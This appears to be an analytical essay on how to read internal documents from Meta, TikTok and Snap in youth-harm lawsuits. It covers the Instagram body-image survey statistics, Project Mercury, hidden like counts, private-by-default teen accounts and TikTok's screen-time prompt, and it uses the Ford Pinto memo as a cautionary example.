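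In the memo on teenagers and dopamine, the author proposed using facts about adolescent biology "to inform product strategy", wrote that "Teens are sensitive to the feel good effects of dopamine", and added, "This presents opportunities for us." The judge treated the memo as evidence of intent. It is the most damaging of the four on motive, because the author saw a weakness in young people and thought of the business. However, the order has an ellipsis just before "This presents opportunities", so a reader can't be sure what "this" was. It is also unclear from the order who wrote the memo or whether anyone built a feature on the idea. In the quoted passage, the author recognizes that teenagers are vulnerable but doesn't acknowledge that a product is hurting them or refuse a safety measure.

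All four are much better evidence of what people at Meta knew than of what they could have done about it. Product proposals and launch reviews are more useful than chats for establishing that a remedy existed.

### Whose knowledge counts

By Meta's count, the laws of thirteen of the states required some form of knowledge. Meta argued that nobody could have known it was false to deny social media addiction, because it is not an established condition. It also argued that employees' beliefs do not show what its public speakers knew. For this it cited a 2014 fraud decision by a federal court in Colorado, which held that a plaintiff cannot prove a lie by pooling the knowledge of everyone in a corporation.

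That rule makes sense because a company with tens of thousands of employees will have someone who holds almost any given view. If every employee's views counted as the company's, its executives could hardly make an honest statement on a disputed subject.

The judge did not reject the rule, but she thought that Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis "may have had individualized knowledge". The evidence about Davis was Davis's own email, which mentioned "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction". In 2021 Davis told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Both statements are Davis's, so nobody has to attribute one employee's belief to another. But the order does not date the email, and the "issues" could be complaints from parents as easily as a problem Davis thought was real.

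Judging a statement only by what the speaker knew rewards ignorance. The Daily Journal described the messages about the July 2023 presentation as concerning efforts to limit executives' exposure to information about youth safety. If staff keep bad findings from the people who testify, those people can mislead the public while believing what they say. Meta's standard seems right for deciding whether a particular executive lied, but to decide whether the firm knew, it makes more sense to ask whether anyone with the authority to change the product had the information or had arranged not to receive it.

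### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known misreading of an internal document concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car that went into production in August 1970. Its fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told readers that Ford waited eight years to make changes because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found they would not be profitable. The magazine printed the sums in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

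- **Benefits:** 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million.
- **Costs:** $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, for a total of $137 million.

The table itself should have raised doubts about the common belief that Ford used this calculation to decide to let Pinto drivers burn. Its heading refers to a rollover test, and Ford sold far fewer than 12.5 million Pintos. The article also reported that Ford's director of automotive safety had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation. By the magazine's dating, he sent it about two years after a crash test in December 1970, by which time Pintos were already on the road.

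The law professor Gary Schwartz published the standard correction in 1991. As *A Voice of Reason* (2002) summarizes it, Ford prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo's numbers covered every vehicle the rule would affect, and it did not concern rear-end collisions. The $200,000 value for a life came from the agency, although *Mother Jones* reported that the car industry had pressed the agency to set one.

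Schwartz also disputed the Pinto's reputation as a firetrap. According to figures that *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) takes from his article, Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But the Pinto's rate of fatal fires in rear-end crashes was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is rough because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not in the back, and because the later Pintos had safer tanks.

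A fair amount of the case against Ford still holds. Schwartz concluded that Ford had turned down features that would have made the tank safer in rear-end crashes because they cost about $9 a car. Mother Jones described eleven crash tests from before the car went on sale, in which only three tanks stayed intact, all in cars that engineers had modified. The tests are good evidence that Ford knew of the danger and had possible remedies. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because of another Ford report, from 1971, which recommended saving $20.9 million by putting off protective parts that cost $4 to $8 a car. That report is much closer to what people thought the famous memo was. Ford's critics focused on the memo instead, probably because it included a price for a human life.

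### Testing a charge of cherry-picking

A reader can test Meta's charge of cherry-picking on a single quotation by writing down what it seems to show, then finding the full thread and seeing whether that impression changes. Whether lawyers chose unrepresentative documents from the whole collection is a separate problem.

The Markup, a news site, ran two employees' remarks in the "drug" chat together as the words of one alarmed researcher, and restoring the second speaker helps Meta. But the thread also contains a line about causing "Reward Deficit Disorder", and others in which a writer called the problem "biological and psychological" and the point about dopamine "undeniable". These lines read like someone making an argument, even if the drug comparison was sarcastic. The judge's version still has several ellipses, so the complete exhibit could change this reading again.

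TikTok's dispute over the opium quotation could be easier to settle, because someone outside the company had made the comparison in public. In November 2022, Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, told *60 Minutes* that TikTok's owner kept a "spinach version" for China and shipped "the opium version" to everyone else. If TikTok's document was written after that broadcast, the company's explanation that it was only reporting the comparison is quite plausible, and the sentence before the quotation may confirm it.

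Context can also make a quotation look worse for the firm. In January 2017 a Snap employee reacted to data on Snapstreaks, a feature that counts how many days in a row two friends have exchanged photos or videos. Nearly half of its users were teenagers. The employee wrote that Snap had "tapped into some mass psychosis". On its own, that could be worry or a joke. But in the next sentence the employee was glad that what the team was building would make it "even more fun to streak".

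## Testing what a firm's own research shows about harm

The 2019 email to Mark Zuckerberg contained statistics on problematic use, and how much they should have worried him depends on how reliable they were. Internal research varies in quality as much as published research does. The same set of documents can include a randomized experiment and a quick survey that a product team ran to get ideas, and journalists tend to call both "Meta's own research".

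### What to ask of a study

One test of a firm's research is whether the people surveyed could know the answers to the questions. A fourteen-year-old can report that a stranger sent her a sexual message on Instagram, which is a harm in itself. She is much less able to report that Instagram made her depressed, because she would have to know how she would have felt without it. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, call harms such as sexual contact from strangers and cyberbullying direct, and depression or anxiety that builds up through use indirect. A survey can be good evidence of a direct harm, but to show an indirect one, researchers have to compare users with similar people who used the product less or not at all.

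The next thing to check is who answered. Suppose 13% of respondents report a bad experience, but only 10% of the people invited took part. If nobody else had the experience, the true rate would be 1.3%. That extreme is unlikely, but it shows why a large number of answers does not make up for a low response rate. Researchers also sometimes ask a question only of people who gave a certain answer to an earlier one, so the percentage describes only those people.

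The most important detail for a claim about cause is how people ended up in the groups being compared. If heavy users are more depressed than light users, the app may have caused the depression, or depressed people may use the app more. Random assignment addresses this problem because groups formed by chance should be alike at the start. The choice of outcome also matters, because hopes and beliefs can sway questionnaire answers more easily than a diagnosis or a record of nighttime phone use.

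### Which girls were in "one in three"

The best-known finding in the Haugen files appears on a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The slide comes from a presentation that Instagram staff shared internally in November 2019, based on a survey of 22,410 users in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021). Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which contains the company's later notes on the slides, explains where the one-in-three figure came from.

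The survey covered 22 kinds of trouble, such as sadness, money worries and dislike of one's body. Each user was asked about a random six of these and said whether they had experienced them in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who answered yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over the six countries, answered the follow-up on body image. SoyaCincau (2021) read off the slide that 32.4% of them said Instagram had made things worse, so the famous "one in three" was about 50 girls. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) reports that another 22% said it had made things better and 45.5% said it had made no difference.

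All of those girls had already said they had a problem with body image. Pratiti Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, complained that the press had not made this clear. But The Wall Street Journal (2021) described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". The slide's headline left this out, as Raychoudhury admitted, and so did many people who repeated the headline.

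To get the share of all girls who said Instagram made a body image problem worse, multiply 32.4% by the share who reported such a problem. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the slides, puts that second share at over half for users of all ages. If half of the girls reported a problem, about 16% of all girls, or one in six, would have said Instagram made it worse. The true share was probably higher, because the problem was more common among teenagers than adults. If 70% reported a problem, the result would be about 23%. A fair headline would have been "between one in six and one in four", with a note that this is an estimate.

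Even that is too precise for so few girls. If the researchers had drawn 150 girls at random, the margin of error on 32.4% would be about 7.5 percentage points. Chance could also explain the whole gap between the shares of girls who said "worse" and "better". The sample was not random, and Facebook acknowledges in its notes that its researchers did not adjust for people who did not respond.

Meta's defense relies on answers from the same survey, which have the same flaws. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of the 12 problems shown on the slide, more of the affected girls said Instagram had made things better than worse. Among girls who had been lonely, for example, 51% said better and 13% said worse. But if girls can't tell whether Instagram harms their body image, their answers about loneliness are unreliable too.

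In February 2021 the company surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries, and 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of users overall. The 37% is a share of all the teenage girls surveyed, including those with no existing problem, so the concern about body image remains after the 2019 slide is corrected. The survey still measures only what girls think Instagram does to them.

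A more alarming statistic has the same problem with denominators. Newspapers reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced them to Instagram. Those percentages came from 16 people in a survey of more than 2,500, or less than 1% of everyone surveyed, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021). Both ways of stating the result are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will badly misjudge it.

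### Unwanted advances and Meta's published figures

Arturo Béjar, a second Meta whistleblower, championed a much larger survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Haidt and Rausch report that among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous seven days, and 28% said they had witnessed bullying. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that 26% of users under 16 recalled a bad experience in the past week from seeing hostility toward someone because of race, religion or identity.

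These are mostly direct harms, so the survey needs clear questions but not a control group. Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, objected that the company had surveyed users worldwide and had not defined "unwanted advances" precisely. One girl might count a clumsy compliment from a classmate, while another might count only an adult's demand for nude photos. The objection limits what the survey can show about how serious the advances were. It weakens the basic finding less, because a teenager is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted. Meta's staff also revised the first set of figures downward, so the revised figures are the better ones to use.

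The survey results differ sharply from Meta's public statistics. The company publishes an estimate of what it calls prevalence, the share of all content views that were of material that broke its rules. For most kinds of material, that share is far below 1%. Both sets of numbers can be right, though the gap led critics to suspect that one must be wrong.

Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break a rule, a prevalence of 0.05%, and each teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If these posts were spread randomly, the chance of seeing none in a week would be 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%, so about 39% of teenagers would see at least one. In reality these posts cluster, so some teenagers would see many and the share who saw any would be lower. Even so, the share of teenagers who see at least one in a week will be much higher than the share of views that break a rule.

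Definitions explain more of the gap. Prevalence covers only what Meta's rules forbid, and a man who keeps telling a fourteen-year-old that she is beautiful may not be breaking any. Sexual advances also tend to come in private messages, which a count of post views would miss. Other errors could make the survey's rates too high. People who have had bad experiences may be more likely to respond, and people often remember events as more recent than they were, so some of the advances that teenagers reported from the past week may have happened earlier.

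The survey is more useful to parents who want to know what is likely to happen to their daughter, while prevalence is more useful for checking how much forbidden material gets past Meta's moderators. It is a problem when a company uses prevalence to answer the parents' question.

Critics can also read too much into the survey. Haidt and Rausch apply the 13% to the roughly 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any social media, and get 5.7 million victims in any given week. The correct product is 5.1 million. More importantly, the 13% describes Instagram users aged 13 to 15 around the world, and nobody has shown that it holds for the broader American group.

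### Problematic use: 3% or 58%

In 2018 the company's researchers surveyed 20,000 Facebook users in the United States about problematic use. Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025) reports that 58% had "some level of social media addiction". That total combines 55% with a mild problem and 3.1% with a severe one.

With so many respondents, the margin of error on 58% is less than one percentage point, but the result depends heavily on how severe a problem must be to count. About 11,600 of the people surveyed had a problem if mild cases are included, compared with about 620 if only severe cases are. Haidt and Rausch cite another of Facebook's own figures, 12.5%, for compulsive use that affected people's sleep, work, parenting or relationships.

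Researchers using a scale of this kind usually ask people how often they have certain troubles, such as losing sleep to an app or failing to cut down. They then have to decide how many troubles, and how frequent, count as a problem. A low threshold will include people who sometimes stay up too late scrolling, and calling them addicts is misleading. But a company that published only the 3.1% would also mislead people, because it would leave out the more than half of its users who reported milder trouble. The honest course is to publish the full distribution of answers and the wording of the questions.

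Researchers can test a cut-off by checking whether the people above it behave differently. In 2023, Meta found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were about twice as likely to delete Instagram, which suggests that they meant what they said. Records of late-night use, which Meta has for every user, would be another check.

No cut-off can show what caused the problem, since someone with poor self-control might struggle with whichever app they used. The 2018 survey was about Facebook, so it provides little evidence about teenagers on Instagram. Although 3.1% is a small percentage, it means 3.1 million people with a severe problem for every 100 million who use a product.

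### Project Mercury and what people expect

Project Mercury, whose pilot prompted the remark about tobacco companies, is the only one of the four studies with a design that can show cause. Meta's scientists worked on it with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. Haidt and Rausch give two different accounts of it. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes people giving up both Facebook and Instagram for a month. Their 2026 chapter describes a randomly selected group giving up Facebook for a week. The full study was probably planned to last a month, and the results came from the week-long pilot.

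Besides the drops in depression, anxiety and loneliness, people who stopped using Facebook in the pilot reported comparing themselves with others less. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and added an unhappy face. Meta's staff had described the design as "of much higher quality" than the existing research. But neither account by Haidt and Rausch gives the number of participants, the size of the improvement or the margin of error, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the effect was.

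Meta blamed the "existing media narrative" for tainting the study's results. Stone has since argued, in B2B News's (2025) paraphrase, that the study showed only that people who already believed Facebook was harmful felt better after quitting.

Bad press can't explain the result by itself. If Meta assigned people at random, those who kept using Facebook had read the same news stories as those who quit. The coverage could create a difference between the groups only because participants knew which group they were in. Someone who thinks Facebook is bad for her, and knows she has just given it up, may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. A drug trial controls for this by giving the other group a placebo, but quitting Facebook has no placebo. In principle, expectations could therefore explain the whole improvement, since Meta measured only what participants reported about themselves.

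Evidence from other experiments makes that less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. In a trial by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported small but significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. They also wanted to use Facebook much less afterward, according to CORDIS's *What happens when you quit Facebook*. That is a little harder to explain by people giving the expected answer on a questionnaire, although four weeks away might have broken a habit.

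In a reanalysis that Haidt and Rausch cite, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse on average, while breaks of more than a week made them feel better. If participants were only reporting what they expected to feel, the short breaks should have produced an improvement too. Mercury's pilot lasted exactly a week, though, so it falls between the two groups.

Meta could have tested Stone's explanation directly by asking participants beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them. If those who thought it was harmless improved just as much as those who thought it was harmful, his explanation would fail. The company could also have asked another group to give up a different app, or measured sleep from phone records. If Meta did any of this, publishing the results would help its case considerably.

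### How much the studies add on cause

Haidt and Rausch argue that Mercury, an experiment Meta ran itself, fills the main gap in the case against the company. Critics had long pointed to studies in which heavy users of social media were more depressed, but Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2024 that correlation is not causation. An experiment answers that objection because it can test causation. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that they are "making the case for the prosecution", but they also rely on a good deal of outside research.

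The most important evidence is a 2025 review that pooled 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants. People who cut back on social media improved by 0.19 standard deviations on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. The effect on depression is small. The average person who cut back ended up better off than about 58% of those who carried on as before, compared with 50% if cutting back had no effect. In a trial of 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, some limited social media to an hour a day. After three weeks, they were less depressed and anxious than the comparison group, and slept better.

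The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of only 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the evidence undermines the claim that cutting back on social media would help adolescents. Haidt and Rausch reply that his analysis mixed breaks of a day or two with much longer ones, and included some studies in which nobody had reduced their use.

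The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both sets of results are compatible with a small average benefit from cutting back. Ferguson's interval only just includes zero, and it also includes the 0.19 that the other review found for depression. It is plausible that longer breaks work better, but researchers who split up studies after seeing the results can easily find patterns that are due to chance, so this idea needs testing in new trials.

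For a new, widely covered study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers tracked nearly 400 people aged 18 to 24, and about 80% of them then chose to take a week off social media, PhillyVoice reported. The 295 who did had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia afterward, according to Ammon News' *Study*. Because they chose the break themselves, the result is much more open to Stone's objection than Mercury is.

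Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has been one of the most prominent skeptics. She told NPR that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, but that researchers who compare their use with objective measures find "very little to no connection". Her study of 2,100 young adolescents found little sign that digital technology harmed their well-being. She has also argued in *Nature* that where social media use and depression are linked over time, the more likely reason is that young people who are already unwell use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch answer that the three studies she cited do not support this, and that several large recent studies found that heavy use came before depression.

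Odgers's argument about who uses social media more doesn't apply to Mercury, a randomized experiment, because who quits is random. Her doubts about self-reports do apply to it, and more strongly to the body image slides and the survey on problematic use. Those doubts also make the number of internal studies weaker evidence than it seems. Haidt and Rausch have catalogued 31 by Meta and find them highly consistent, but if teenagers have picked up the idea that social media is bad for them, every survey that asks them about it will be biased in the same direction.

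Researchers also disagree about whether a small average effect matters. Haidt and Rausch take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, and treat a score below 41 as a sign of probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in well-being in the 2025 review, that share would drop to about 5%, reducing the rate of probable depression by roughly a third.

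The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a fifth of a standard deviation out of hand, but it assumes that everybody gains by the same amount. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, told NPR that there seems to be a small group of severely depressed teenagers for whom social media has a bigger effect, "for better and for worse". If some of the people nearest the line are getting support online that they can't get elsewhere, the true fall would be smaller. It could also be larger, because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, and an experiment on individuals can't show what would happen if they all left together.

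Mercury adds little to this, because one pilot of unknown size would barely change an average drawn from 32 trials. It is interesting mainly because its researchers believed they had found harm while working for a company that had no wish to find any. The lawyers suing Meta still have to address the wider literature, and Christakis (2026), an expert report for the plaintiffs, includes a chapter on "high profile dissenting studies", Ferguson's among them.

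### A weak study can still be a warning

Although a study must be right to prove that a product hurt people, even a mistaken one can prove that a firm was warned, if it reached someone with the power to act and gave them good reason to look further. Drug companies are used to this distinction, because they are expected to record and look into a doctor's report that a patient fell ill after taking a pill, even though the report does not show that the pill was to blame.

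By that standard, the body image slides are strong evidence, despite the sample of only 150 girls. Instagram's own well-being team wrote "we make body image issues worse" and presented it to colleagues. In its notes, Facebook dismissed the causal language as "myopic" but concluded that body image and social comparison mattered to its users. Raychoudhury also pointed to product changes that the company's research had prompted. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Meta ignored its researchers, but it also concedes that Meta knew what they had found.

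Meta's survey of more than 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists, therapists and social workers is similar. Of these, 81% said that social media makes anxiety disorders worse in their patients, and 78% said the same of depressive disorders. Clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell, and they can't observe the same patient with and without Instagram, so their opinions are poor evidence of cause. But given these responses, Meta can hardly say that nobody raised the possibility that social media was making patients worse.

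Outside research can also serve as a warning once it circulates inside the firm. The presentation that led one Meta employee to write that "some of our users are addicted to our products" included an experiment in which a month's break from Facebook improved people's well-being. Some of Meta's data scientists had read about the experiment, whoever ran it.

The worse a potential harm is, the less evidence a firm should need before acting. Sixteen teenagers are far too few to estimate how often Instagram leads to suicidal thoughts, but they are enough to justify finding out. The same number of complaints about something minor, such as a new font, would not justify further research.

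A warning does not show that a firm knew its product was harmful, because the firm could know that only if it was true. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said after Meta settled that the state had evidence that "the product was dangerous and they knew it was dangerous", according to NewsChannel 5's *Internal Meta documents were at the center*. His claim about what Meta knew therefore depends on showing that the product was dangerous. The body image slides alone would support a more modest claim, that Meta's researchers suspected Instagram was hurting some girls and told their colleagues. Mercury supports a stronger claim, because it gave Meta experimental evidence that pointed to harm.

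Meta's criticisms of its own research are mostly sound, but a better study could fix nearly all the faults they describe. Meta could enlarge a sample of 150 girls, follow people over time and randomly assign some of them to use the product less. It could do this more cheaply than any university, and it already had records of what its users saw. Mercury was meant to be such a study, but Meta stopped it after the pilot.

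## Measuring how much growth a safety measure cost

Meta stopped Project Mercury, but it constantly runs other experiments to decide whether to change its products. When a team proposes a safety measure, an experiment can estimate both how much harm the measure would prevent and how much use or revenue the firm would lose. With both numbers, a reader can see how much use or revenue the firm was unwilling to give up to prevent a given amount of harm. For many rejected measures, however, the public documents give only the loss.

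### How a firm tests a safety measure

In the usual experiment, an A/B test, the firm makes a change for a randomly chosen group of users and leaves the app as it was for another group. After a few weeks it compares the two, mainly on growth metrics such as how many people open the app each day, how long they stay and how much advertising revenue they bring in. The app logs these automatically, so a large test can detect a loss of a fraction of 1%.

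Teams also work within guardrails, or limits on how much a change may worsen some measure before the firm blocks it. In a lawsuit against TikTok's owner, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce the time people spend on the app, including safety changes.

A guardrail can protect safety as well as growth. Meta allowed changes to its ranking algorithm, which picks the posts people see, to make safety worse by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general, according to the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. The looser limit for teenagers looks backwards, though there may be an innocent reason, since Meta has fewer teenage users than adult ones and results for a smaller group vary more by chance. But Meta's own expert conceded it was "intuitively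 plausible" that the limit protected teenagers less than it should.

The last step is a launch review, in which managers look at the results and decide whether to release, alter or drop the change. The document a team prepares for this review is usually the best record of a trade-off, because it lists the benefits and drawbacks together and shows who recommended what.

### The exchange rate

A safety measure's exchange rate is the harm it prevents divided by the growth the firm loses by adopting it. Suppose a filter would stop 1,000 threatening messages a day and lose the firm 100 daily users. Its exchange rate is 10 messages per lost user. If the firm refuses the filter, it has shown that it would not give up one user to stop 10 threatening messages. If it later accepts a filter that stops 50 messages per lost user, the lowest exchange rate it will accept is between 10 and 50.

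Let *H* be the harm avoided, *G* the growth lost, and *w* the most growth the firm would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The firm should adopt the measure when *w* × *H* is greater than *G*. A refusal therefore implies that *w* is at most *G*/*H*, and an acceptance implies that it is at least *G*/*H*. *H* and *G* should be the values the managers believed when they decided, even if those later turned out to be wrong.

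Managers may have had good reason to doubt that the filter would work. If they gave it only a one-in-four chance, they expected it to stop an average of 250 threatening messages, not 1,000. Their refusal then shows only that they were unwilling to lose one user for every 2.5 threats stopped, which is much easier to defend.

If privacy law forbids the filter, or nobody can get it to work, the firm's refusal to use it is not evidence of how the firm values safety.

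The firm may also have had a better plan. If its engineers were building another filter that would stop 900 messages and lose only 10 users, then by refusing the original filter, the firm declined to lose 90 more users to stop 100 more messages. A reader should check that the plan was real, ideally by finding out whether the firm ever released the other filter.

### Hiding like counts

In 2019 Instagram began testing Project Daisy, which hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see their own. Its designers hoped teenagers would worry less about how their posts compared, and they wanted to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing". The test results were in Frances Haugen's files, and the Harvard working paper *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces them with confidence intervals.

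Daisy reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Users spent 0.29% less time on the app and clicked on 0.92% fewer ads. The working paper states that engagement also fell significantly among teenagers, which is true of likes and comments, but the declines in their time on the app and number of sessions were small enough to be due to chance.

Daisy's benefit was limited to how younger users thought about likes. After seven weeks, those with Daisy scored 2.44 on a question about how often they compared their likes with other people's, while those without it scored 2.64. They also cared slightly less about how many likes they got. But they reported feeling no better while looking at their feed, averaging 3.51 with Daisy and 3.52 without. Older users felt slightly worse with Daisy after three weeks, though that difference had mostly gone by week seven.

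The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that Meta shelved Daisy "despite improving users' well-being", which goes further than these results. But they cite another internal document, in which researchers concluded that Daisy would make people "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". Those researchers may have asked a different question, since a person can make fewer painful comparisons without enjoying the app more.

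Daisy's exchange rate was a 0.20-point reduction in comparison per 1% of revenue lost, but this estimate is very imprecise. The true revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%, so the exchange rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 points per 1% of revenue. Nobody knows how much distress a fifth of a point represents.

Meta's researchers recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, but called the decision "a judgment call". They cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. They recommended dropping it on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". A later document gave Instagram's leaders two options: launch Daisy with adjustments and more research, or block it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was "unconvinced" a full rollout would be positive.

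Instagram released Daisy in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. It explained that hidden likes were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", because people use the counts to see what is popular. In the test, users with Daisy did find it harder to tell which posts were popular. That is a reason to give people a choice, but Instagram could have done so by hiding likes by default and letting users turn them back on. The loss of revenue better explains why it left them visible.

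The default setting greatly affected how many people used Daisy. According to the school districts' brief, only 0.72% of users chose the new controls after the launch, and only 3.48% of young Instagram users turned them on between January 2023 and March 2025. If the growth lost to Daisy and its benefits are both roughly proportional to the number of people using it, making it optional removed more than 95% of each and left the ratio between them about the same.

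Meta's refusal to hide likes by default is weak evidence that it would give up little growth for well-being, because the benefit of hiding them was doubtful. One employee complained that "the bar for well-being" improvements was "too high to be achievable". Checking this complaint would require the record of Zuckerberg's review in February 2020. A colleague later wrote that Instagram would need "stronger evidence than it had" at that meeting, but it is not clear what evidence would have been enough.

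### Private accounts for teenagers

Meta's growth team was more directly involved in the dispute over whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default. All of the internal evidence here comes from the school districts' brief, so the plaintiffs selected it.

In the fall of 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost everyone in the study thought that younger and new users should start with a private account, and the researcher recommended private accounts for all teenagers. Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect on use. A member of that team wrote, "This will likely smash engagement," and asked, "What's the rationale for the push?"

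The idea came back in March 2020 under the name "Smart Defaults". The growth team estimated that it would reduce the number of monthly teenage users by 1.5 million a year. In April, leaders told the researchers that private accounts would get no new default settings and asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made".

In August 2020 Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default. Only the growth team opposed the change, predicting that it would leave Instagram with 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch it that year. In 2021 it released a weaker version, in which new users under 16 saw a screen asking whether they wanted a public or a private account, with "private" already selected. Meta did not make all teenagers' accounts private by default until the end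 of 2024, about five years after a researcher proposed it.

Unlike most cases, this one has estimates of both the harm and the lost growth. According to a Meta presentation, private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions in direct messages a day, or about 1.97 billion a year. Dividing that by 1.5 million lost users gives roughly 1,300 unwanted interactions avoided for each teenage user lost.

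An internal slide from 2018, listed by The Tech Oversight Project, put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. At that price, 1.5 million teenagers are worth $405 million, so preventing each unwanted interaction would have cost Meta about 21 cents. Most of these messages were probably spam or clumsy flirting. But if even one in a thousand led to serious harm, Meta turned down the chance to prevent each such case for about $200.

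These sums could be far off. A 13-year-old is probably worth more to Meta than a 17-year-old, who has fewer teenage years left on the app. Some of the lost teenagers might have come back. The two estimates may also describe different plans, because one version of the 2020 proposal covered only new accounts. That version would have prevented few messages at first and more each year as new teenagers joined. The lawyers also multiplied 5.4 million by 365 to accuse Meta of allowing 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", although they had earlier described the same figure only as unwanted interactions, some of which could have come from classmates.

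Even so, this is the strongest of the four cases for drawing an inference from a refusal. Meta's lawyers were in favor, so the law was probably not the obstacle. Instagram already had private accounts, so a technical obstacle is unlikely. The alternative was to encourage teenagers to choose privacy, and Meta had reason to expect that few would, because only 0.08% of young users had turned on an existing tool for limiting comments and messages from strangers.

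Two researchers gave the firm's explanation in an April 2020 note, arguing that stricter defaults would block "an important way that new users form positive connections with people they don't know". This is a reasonable point about a social network, but the researchers wrote it after their leaders had asked for a story, and one of them had privately said that Meta should "man up and default people". Meta responded to the brief in general by complaining about "cherry-picked quotes".

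The best evidence for Meta comes from an employee who disliked the 2021 version and wrote that it had a "terrible impact on teen engagement" and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". If that is right, the projection of 5.4 million may have been far too high. But the weaker version may have done less than the original plan would have, or the integrity metrics may have counted only messages that broke Meta's rules, which many unwanted messages don't. Instagram also implemented the block poorly. In February 2022, staff found that teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they had no connection to, partly because the block did not cover users whose age Meta could not predict.

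Counting unwanted messages to teenagers before and after the change, with a comparison group, would show which explanation is right, and Meta could easily have done this. The notes from the August 2020 decision would also help, since the brief names the teams that gave advice but not the person who overruled five of them.

### TikTok's one-hour prompt

In 2023 TikTok introduced a prompt that appears once a teenager has spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. Teenagers can enter a four-digit code to continue. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that they averaged about 108.5 minutes a day before TikTok tested the prompt and about 107 with it, a fall of 1.4%.

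Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that TikTok judged its screen-time prompt mainly by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that reducing time on the app was not among its measures of success. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. Their use fell by about a minute and a half a day.

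The federal plaintiffs seem to describe the same approach. A TikTok product document on screen-time tools stated, "Our goal is not to reduce time spent", and set a maximum acceptable loss of time for heavy users and minors. The number is redacted in the school districts' brief. It may be the 10% in Kentucky's complaint, but nobody outside the case can confirm that.

It is impossible to calculate how much growth TikTok gave up for each gain in safety from the prompt, because it did not compare time on the app, a growth metric, with any measure of sleep, mood or schoolwork. For a tool meant to curb overuse, lost time is also the closest thing to a benefit. Capping lost time therefore limits how well the tool is allowed to work, whatever it does for teenagers' health.

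The average may also hide a useful effect. If one teenager in ten used the prompt to stop 15 minutes earlier and nobody else changed, the average would fall by exactly a minute and a half. This would fit the company's explanation that it wanted to give users in the United States "agency", while Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, focused on addiction. A tool for people who want to use the app less could be worth having even if most users ignore it. But then the company should have measured whether those people cut down, which can't be judged from good press.

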